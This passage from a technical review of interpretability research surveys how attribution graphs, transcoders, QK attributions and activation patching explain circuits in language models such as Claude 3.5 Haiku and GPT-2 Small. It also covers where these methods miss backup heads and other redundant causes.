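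The successful case studies used less strict tests, which is why these results seem at odds with them. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturbed whole groups of features, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the layer range with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed too little. Even then, exact predictions could fail. With the features for the 6 in 36 + 59 reversed, the model answered 98, which has the same final digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

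Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test knock-on effects more directly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They built graphs for five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. In one task, the models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "a" or "an".

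They then intervened on these planning features. Setting them to zero made the correct article less likely on "an" examples, and multiplying them by five on examples the model had gotten wrong made "an" much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. When the researchers froze all other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, the effects were much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence must therefore pass through the intermediate features, as the graphs indicated.

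The same interventions had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", although both groups had roughly equal numbers of planning features. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features matter more when a model has to overcome its tendency to produce the more common word. The graphs helped to identify both the path and the condition under which it matters, but only because they made a graph for every example and compared the two groups.

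### The right activations by another route

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs but compute them differently than the layer does. Researchers use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that the transcoder computes them the same way. This requirement is separate from the faithfulness score for circuits.

Ameisen and colleagues found a likely failure on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this path to layer 1 features that write to many later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, shortens the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and lowers the risk that one missing feature will break the chain.

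In the per-layer graph, however, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph reaches the right answer but omits connections that the model uses to produce it.

Two toy models show why training can lead to such errors. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated list, 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, the transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this whole list and reproduced it. One active feature then replaced three, which lowered the sparsity penalty. A graph for that input would show each output depending on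 all three numbers together, a conditional connection that the original function lacks.

Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He describes the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the opposite error, in which a real conditional connection disappears. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), as they describe in a longer account on the forum LessWrong. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer, a two-input threshold unit like the one above, becomes active only if both are true.

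A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table, in which four first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly. Four more activated when one of the XORs was false. The attribution graph would show the original inputs leading straight to the answer, with no connection from the XORs. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the true two-step circuit.

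The sparsity penalty favours the lookup table. A feature that writes vectors of equal length to four layers has a joined decoder only twice as long as that of a feature that writes to one layer, because the joined length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. Four separate features would incur the penalty four times. Writing to more layers therefore adds less penalty than activating an intermediate feature. The researchers suggest penalising each layer's decoder separately, but they had not tested this. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

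Another reader objected that a lookup table matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed testing inputs other than the 16 used in training. The researchers answered that two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently inside. This matters in practice for conditional connections, because anyone who used the lookup table to choose an intervention would not know that the XORs existed.

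It is less clear how often this happens in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the answer in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly. The two methods also led to different explanations of how the model recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, but the per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for words about selling.

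The verb features were real in the sense that they were active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer transcoder. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the per-layer graph could be the one with invented structure. They also note that lookup tables may be impractical when there are far more than 16 possible inputs.

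*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a variant that routes more of a graph's influence through features, and less through error terms, than three other designs do. Neither this measure nor better reconstruction can establish whether the features follow the original model's steps.

### A replication on GPT-2 Small

Goodfire, a company outside Anthropic, checked circuit tracing in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It chose the later-year task described above, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", because Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had partly worked out in 2023 how GPT-2 Small does the task. They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

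Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token. The replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, which Goodfire considers consistent with the Anthropic results. Goodfire built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. It then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible answer.

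The graph identified relevant features without the specially designed experiments of the 2023 study. But many of these features did not compare years as the neurons did. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 for almost any starting year, so it could favour 62 after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14, and a third contributed only when the starting year was 11. A fourth, ranked 14th of 137 in influence, promoted small years, which works against the task. Some features followed other patterns, such as promoting even years after odd ones.

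Goodfire suggests that selecting features on a single prompt may have brought in distracting ones, and that averaging over several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The researchers measured only each feature's direct contribution to the output and did not ablate features, so the replication is better evidence that the method finds relevant features than that its edges are accurate. On the 1711 graph alone, a feature that works for only one starting year looks the same as one that works for all of them, so Goodfire had to change the year to tell them apart.

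## Can the methods explain why attention links one token to another?

Freezing the attention pattern makes an attribution graph easier to compute, but on some prompts the graph then omits the step that most needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built for this prompt, a strong edge runs directly from features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". The edge is accurate, since attention did copy the name, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token and not to "visiting" or "sad".

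The graph also sums the contributions of all attention heads, so a reader can't see which heads carried the edge. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to include both missing pieces.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head first computes a raw score for every token it could attend to. For a query position q, where the head is writing, and a key position k, which it might attend to, the score is

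S(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are the head's fixed query and key matrices. The formula omits a constant scale factor. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to give the attention weights.

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream rewrites each vector as a sum of active features, plus a bias and an error. Substituting these sums into the score gives

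S(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) · aⱼ(k) · (vᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vⱼ) + terms containing a bias or an error

where aᵢ(q) is the activation of feature i at the query position and vᵢ is its decoder vector. Each term in the double sum is the QK attribution of one pair of features. The part in brackets is fixed, like a virtual weight, and the activations come from the prompt. All the terms together add up exactly to the head's score.

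Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The table uses made-up numbers to show how a head might score the earlier "Sue". Each cell is the product of the two activations and the fixed weight for that pair.

| Query feature on "Mary" | Key feature: token after "Mary" (activation 1.5) | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token is "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
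| Name of an aunt or uncle (activation 1) | 1 × 1.5 × −0.2 = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

Most of the 4.7 score comes from two pairs, one matching the word "Mary" and the other matching the topic of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a similar prompt, where both matches contributed independently and the mixed pairs contributed little. They call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. For example, the query bias also interacted with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

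### Which heads carried the edge

A QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions. To decide which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, the amounts that individual heads contributed to an edge. If source feature s and target feature t are in adjacent layers, the loading of head h is

aₛ · aₜ · (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · A_h(pₛ, pₜ)

O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and A_h(pₛ, pₜ) is the attention weight between the positions of the two features. If the features have activations of 2 and 3, a head with an OV term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another head with an OV term of 0.1 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of only 0.54. A head can therefore attend strongly to the right token but contribute little to the edge. The loadings add up to the attention part of the edge, and the rest passes through the MLP or straight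 along the residual stream.

This calculation is simple only when a single attention layer separates the two features. Transcoder features may be many layers apart, and at each layer in between, information can pass through a head or bypass the attention block. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each one and 371,293 routes across five layers, before counting the different tokens a route could pass through. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

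Kamath and colleagues solved this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through two heads in sequence. They had also tried placing features only on the attention outputs, alongside transcoders for the MLPs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

Unlike transcoders, these autoencoders leave the MLP in place, so attributions through it are no longer linear and the researchers have to trace them with gradients. A gradient describes small changes around one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting edges may be uninterpretable or highly specific to that prompt. Their graphs show more about attention than the earlier transcoder graphs did, but less about MLPs.

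Researchers can also retrain the model so that each head attends to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in a model with sparse attention than in ordinary GPT-2.

### Names, opposites and correct answers

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges into "Sally". Their scores combined two heuristics, one favouring any name and one favouring names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" onto "Sally" by matching first-name features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. The copied information activated features for "last token was Aunt". On this prompt, the heads relied on broader categories as well as the exact token match usually attributed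 to induction heads.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token only where the selected heads compute their attention scores, leaving the information that the heads could copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names, which is good evidence that these features directed the attention.

The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers compensate, a form of self-repair. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation of the group of heads than for an explanation of any single head in it.

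A different method gave a similar result on GPT-2. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into components and applies them to an indirect object identification prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". In one induction head, a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name contributed most to the attention. Editing these components removed the induction pattern entirely.

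The French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" means "The opposite of 'small' is", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness but didn't show what reversed the meaning. Kamath and colleagues traced those edges to a limited set of heads. When they inhibited "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to predict "grand" and instead predicted "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The link from small to large thus depends on a third group of features, which respond to the request for an opposite.

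Their example is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). The model answers B, and the original graph traced this output only to the "B" token in the prompt. QK attributions showed that the relevant heads favour tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. The query bias always produces this preference, and query features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer strengthen it. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into option A or C, the model's answer changed as expected from this mechanism.

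They could not establish how the model identifies 1945 as correct in the first place. In the graph, features for 1945 as the end of the war appear to combine with features from the question, but error nodes hide what other tokens contribute. The explanation of attention therefore ends at a feature whose origin is unclear.

The best evidence that attention can control which connection operates comes from how a model answers a yes-or-no question. The model outputs "yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, fairly similar features on the word "banana" feed the part of the network that determines the answer, but the edges run through different heads. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together and promotes a feature for plausible properties, while another set attends when they clash and promotes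 a feature for discordant statements.

On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the query input to these heads. Attention moved from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers did not find clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the statement.

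### Competition between tokens

A QK attribution explains a raw score, but what a head copies depends on the attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the tokens. In the "Mary Sue" example, removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sue" lowers its score from 4.7 to 2.7, so the attribution is 2. If the only other token has a score of 3.7, the attention on "Sue" drops from 73% to 27%. If the other token has a score of 0, the same change lowers the attention only from 99% to 94%.

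Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores at every position, including the negative contributions, so they have the necessary information, but they have to find the inhibitory effects that matter by hand. The same difficulty arises without a prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes query-key scores between features directly from the weights, but notes that a raw score doesn't show whether a token will win the competition for attention. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a tracing method, based on attention-causal communication, that uses the attention weight itself and accounts for this competition.

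Because tokens compete for attention, a connection can depend on the absence of a word. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for such cases in GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and tried to describe when each output feature is active. One feature, which appears to detect web addresses, responds to "com" after "://". If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature.

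Friedman and colleagues found these distractors by taking the pair of input features that should activate an output feature most strongly, then searching the weights for another key feature with a higher attention score and a negative effect on the output. Between 5 and 25% of texts with the activating pattern also contained the distractor, and the output feature was weaker in those texts on average. When they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, each copy lowered the activation further. They give inconsistent figures for how common distractors are, ranging from over a quarter of features to a majority of those with an activating pattern. Even the lower figure matters, because a reader who looks only at the texts that activate a feature most will rarely see the word that suppresses it.

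They also tested simpler rules, which predict that a feature is active whenever one of a list of token patterns appears. About 100 patterns described a majority of features well, although the rules did worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 texts where it was completely inactive. A few features followed neither kind of rule. One in the first layer depended on a count, becoming stronger as the word "games" occurred more often.

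Another gap is the effect of position. Many current models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors inside each head, so the distance between two tokens affects the score without appearing in any residual stream feature. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should presumably attend to the nearest title, but Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work. Friedman and colleagues describe a similar problem, where pairing "If" with "then" raises the score but a large distance between them lowers it. A rule for such a head would have to weigh both effects, but their rules consider only one feature at each token.

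### The same heads on ordinary text

An explanation based on one prompt can describe a head too narrowly. Kamath and colleagues label heads by what they do on the prompt being studied and don't expect those labels to cover everything the heads do. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines this with an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text, along with its QK attributions. The paper reports that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

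The head that selects multiple-choice answers was most active on texts that contained no multiple-choice questions. It also operated in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers, with entirely different features active in each setting. In the residual stream, the "correct answer" feature is nearly orthogonal to features that mark other kinds of relevant content, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The head therefore seems to attend to whatever content the model is about to repeat, such as a correct answer. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but they have examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test.

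Another head has several unrelated functions. Earlier work had linked it to measuring the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words. Its query, key and output activations formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. QK attributions suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The attention patterns and attributions had not revealed this limit.

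Luger and colleagues had more success stating a condition for a head that connects places. They generated 185 sentences that list five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This preference comes from the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the matrices transform them, the similarity falls to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities is about zero.

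The rule was much less clear on natural text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that word from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But when they tried 51 other African countries, the median weight was only 0.27, so being a different country is not enough to produce strong attention. They consider the rule a partial account of what this head does with places.

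All of these analyses cover one pair of tokens at a time. A head could follow a priority rule, such as attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, just by giving the first kind higher scores. Luger and colleagues point out that their approach would not detect such a rule.

### Looking for a named property

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, study query and key vectors directly, without a trained dictionary of features. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category that the prompt asks about, and collect query-key pairs that match on it and pairs that don't. They then calculate

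ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where q and k are a head's query and key vectors and E is an average over many examples. If everything else is equal between the two groups, the difference contains only the interaction due to that property. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, then gives the directions that represent the property in queries and in keys, and shows how many dimensions it uses.

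In a toy model with known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions when the attention head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When it had too few, the head compressed the properties into overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them properly.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some attention heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one dimension. When the researchers swapped the components along these dimensions between two items, much of the attention moved to an item in the wrong category. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the head must also use something the researchers had not identified.

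The prompts in the second task assign nine objects to labelled boxes and ask which box contains one of them. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They used the order in which the objects appeared, which occupied two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object, which occupied nine or ten. Changing both components moved most of the attention to a different box, while changing random directions had a negligible effect. The order component also worked for objects that the researchers had not used to find it.

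These tests use 2,000 or 3,000 prompts to find each set of directions and 1,000 to test it, far more than the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they are better evidence about when a connection operates. However, the prompts all follow templates, and the researchers have to name a property before they can look for it. The method shows how much of each raw score the named properties leave unexplained.

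### Following queries, keys and values back to the input

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces attention through whole components instead of features. It treats both attention heads and MLPs as lookups, in which a score selects keys and the output is a weighted sum of their values. The method starts from the model's answer and divides credit among the components that contributed to it. At each head, it splits the credit equally among the query, key and value inputs, and repeats the process until it reaches the input tokens. The method takes one run of the model and needs no trained dictionary.

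They tested it on indirect object identification, using 100 prompts. When they traced only keys in GPT-2 Small, the correct name got more credit than the first mention of the other name on 55–78% of prompts, depending on the variant. When they traced queries, keys and values, this rose to 99%. Tracing only keys therefore misses much of the relevant information, which affects the answer by changing where heads attend or what they copy.

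The method also recovered three connections between groups of heads that researchers had established by intervention. In each case, the expected heads were among the top 100 contributors in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. But Chen and colleagues had to specify in advance whether to look at the query, key or value input. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads get large scores simply because so many paths pass through them. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know which filter to use.

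In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention of the repeated name consistently got less credit than the first, as expected from the known mechanism. Chen and colleagues haven't tried other tasks. Their traces describe what the model computed on a prompt, so they can't predict what the model would do if a component changed.

### Attention behaviours that span several heads

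A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In attention superposition, the model spreads one behaviour across several heads, so no single head shows it clearly. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this in *Progress on Attention* using multi-token transcoders, which are trained substitutes for an attention layer. Each transcoder feature activates at one token and writes its output to other tokens, weighted by its own fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns.

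The researchers trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. Many were easy to interpret, including one that attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. For the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret. In a related experiment, an autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately.

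Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence for attention superposition across heads and layers, but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. The results could also arise from several heads that do similar things and are each understandable alone. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of attention superposition from a real language model. The closest candidate may be in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which identifies a pair of query and key components involved in attention to recent tokens across several heads. Ablating the query component greatly reduced that attention. However, one of those heads attends mostly to the previous token by itself, so a researcher could have recognised the behaviour without combining heads.

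Multi-token transcoders use the original model's attention patterns, so they show what information moves between which tokens but not why the heads attend there. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn the reasons directly, using query features that each interact with only one matching key feature. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the match to the real attention patterns, and adding more barely improved it. The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional features may be unable to reproduce the computation that determines where a head attends.

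## What is missed when components are tested one at a time?

Most circuit searches change one component at a time and rank the components by how much the output changes. This works if a component's effect doesn't depend on what the others are doing. In GPT-2 Small, that assumption fails for some of the most closely studied attention heads in any model, because backup heads compensate when those heads are disabled, an effect called self-repair.

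### Noising and denoising

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the patch matters. In noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt but replaces a component's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If performance drops, the component was necessary. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's activation from the clean prompt. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

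Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output on clean prompt a when component M has its value from corrupted prompt a′. The two measurements are

noising: NIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Y is usually the logit margin between the right answer and a wrong one. NIE is the natural indirect effect, and PIE is the pure indirect effect. The names are easy to confuse because Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect matches what later authors call the pure indirect effect.

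Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to both words together. Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising reveals only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted.

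Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for every component and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy published in 2024, estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the estimate under noising is

EAP(u → v) = (u(a) − u(a′)) · ∂Y/∂v

The first factor is the change in the sender's output between the two prompts. The second is the slope of Y with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt, which one backward pass computes for all receivers. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points on a straight line between the two inputs, which captures some of the curvature that a single point misses. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) warns that such gradient scores can fail to identify the computations that affect the output.

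### A primary component and its backup

Suppose that on the clean prompt, a primary component P outputs 1 and a signal s equals 1. A backup B computes ReLU(s − 2P), and the model's output is P + B. On the corrupted prompt, P, s and B are all zero. The table shows what noising does to the clean run.

| Components noised | P | B | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
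| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the two components has an effect of zero when tested alone, but their joint effect is 1. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. A search that ranks components by the effect of noising each one alone would discard both.

Denoising finds the primary, since inserting P = 1 into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. But it misses the backup, whose activation is zero on both prompts. EAP also gives the primary a score of 1 and the backup a score of zero. The primary scores 1 because the backup stays off when P changes only slightly. That score is reasonable for ranking the primary, but it wrongly implies that removing the primary would eliminate the output.

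*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that methods based on single counterfactual changes systematically miss redundant causes, and connects this to an older problem in the theory of causation. Overdetermination occurs when several causes are each sufficient for an effect. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a second would have done so if the first had failed.

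### Which direction finds which gate

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes AND, OR and additive gates, and works out what each patching direction can detect when an experimenter changes one input at a time.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs every input | Output fails, so noising finds all inputs | No change, so denoising misses them |
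| OR: needs any one input | No change, so noising misses them | Output returns, so denoising finds all inputs |
| Additive: sums its inputs | Output falls partway | Output rises partway |

Most circuit searches use noising, so OR gates are their main weakness. Gradient estimates miss the edges into these gates entirely. A greedy search removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal that does no harm. It retains one input of each OR gate, because removing the first input does no harm but then removing the other does. The circuit it returns therefore depends on the order of the search.

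Learned masks train a number for each edge that determines whether to keep it. They have a similar problem because the result depends on the starting values. In tests on GPT-2 Small with 5,000-edge circuits for the indirect object task, pairs of masks trained from different random seeds disagreed on about 510 more edges with noising alone than with both noising and denoising.

The gates also show why the smallest circuit that preserves performance on a task may differ from the smallest circuit whose removal destroys that performance. The first needs every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. The second needs only one edge of each AND gate but every edge of each OR gate. Both need all the additive edges.

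The researchers propose running an existing search in both directions, noising and denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. They checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but little damage for OR gates. Most OR gates joined heads with the same known function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

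This method gives better information about redundancy, but the labels depend on how the searches are set up. If the search in one direction returns many more edges than the other, some additive edges get the wrong label, so the researchers match the two circuits in size. The share of each gate type also varies with the search method. The combined circuits preserve no more of the model's performance than circuits found by noising alone, and the researchers describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

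Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the toy backup fits this only partly. Both inputs to an ordinary OR gate are active on the clean prompt, so denoising can restore either. A fully dormant backup has no clean activation to restore, and running both noising and denoising would still miss it.

### Self-repair in GPT-2 Small

Kevin Wang and colleagues described the best-known backups in 2023, when they mapped how GPT-2 Small completes the indirect object prompt about Mary and John. Three name mover heads copy the correct name to the output. After knocking out all three, the researchers found eight other heads whose direct effect on the answer exceeded their 2% threshold. They called these heads backup name movers, though only four behaved much like the originals.

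*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. Removing the three primaries lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing primaries and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Also in 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that later layers compensate when an experimenter ablates an earlier one, and named this the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Because the compensation is partial, testing components one at a time often still finds a primary component, but can rank it far too low.

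### The interaction inside a single patch

A patch on one component can include the influence of others even when no backup takes over. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising differ by an exact amount:

NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it, including the residual stream and other heads in the same layer. For the primary in the toy model, NIE is 0 and PIE is 1, so INT is −1.

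The interaction is small when the clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations, and zero when the later layers respond linearly between those activations. The researchers compared how noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the name task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names, but 0.509 when they replaced them with three different names. The same replacement in GPT-2 Medium gave a correlation of 0.15.

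In GPT-2 Small, noising and denoising each rank a different group of important heads too low. The name mover that denoising ranks first, with a score of 2.575, scores only 0.294 with noising and falls to rank 12. The four backups that resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

Nine heads help detect which name occurs twice. Noising ranks all nine in its top 26, but denoising ranks only one that high, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for them to detect.

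A group of heads can change from helping to hurting when other heads are patched. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that patching the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so once the circuit was patched, patching the other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.08. With the circuit intact, patching those same 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44, which means they were helping. A single importance score for the 118 heads would hide this dependence.

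Common tests on artificial models may overlook the problem. Many groups check circuit methods on small transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from known programs. In 99 of the 129 such models examined, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and prompt pair tested. A method can therefore do well on these models without showing that it can handle backups.

### Removing the primaries first

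Testing every combination would reveal all interactions, but there are too many combinations. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples. Gong and colleagues reduce the search by asking which heads become more important after an analyst removes a known set S:

score(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present)

E measures the size of the change in the output distribution, with more weight on likely tokens. In the toy model, removing B has no effect while P is present and an effect of 1 after P is gone, whereas removing an irrelevant component has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that separate measurements on the intact model cannot always distinguish a component like B from an irrelevant one. They also prove that the change in u's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S, including those among three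 or more components. The method, conditional co-ablation, measures this total without testing every subset of S.

When S was the three name movers, it ranked a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. Measuring importance only after removing the name movers gave 75.8%, so comparing importance before and after the removal helps. The top of the list still mixed backups with other heads, with an average precision of 0.557, where 1 would mean all eight backups came first.

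To check whether similar damage elsewhere would also reveal the backups, the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads that matched the primaries in depth and in their effect on the output. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups. In another test, they removed the primaries and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs so that they could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead, although the random result varied widely.

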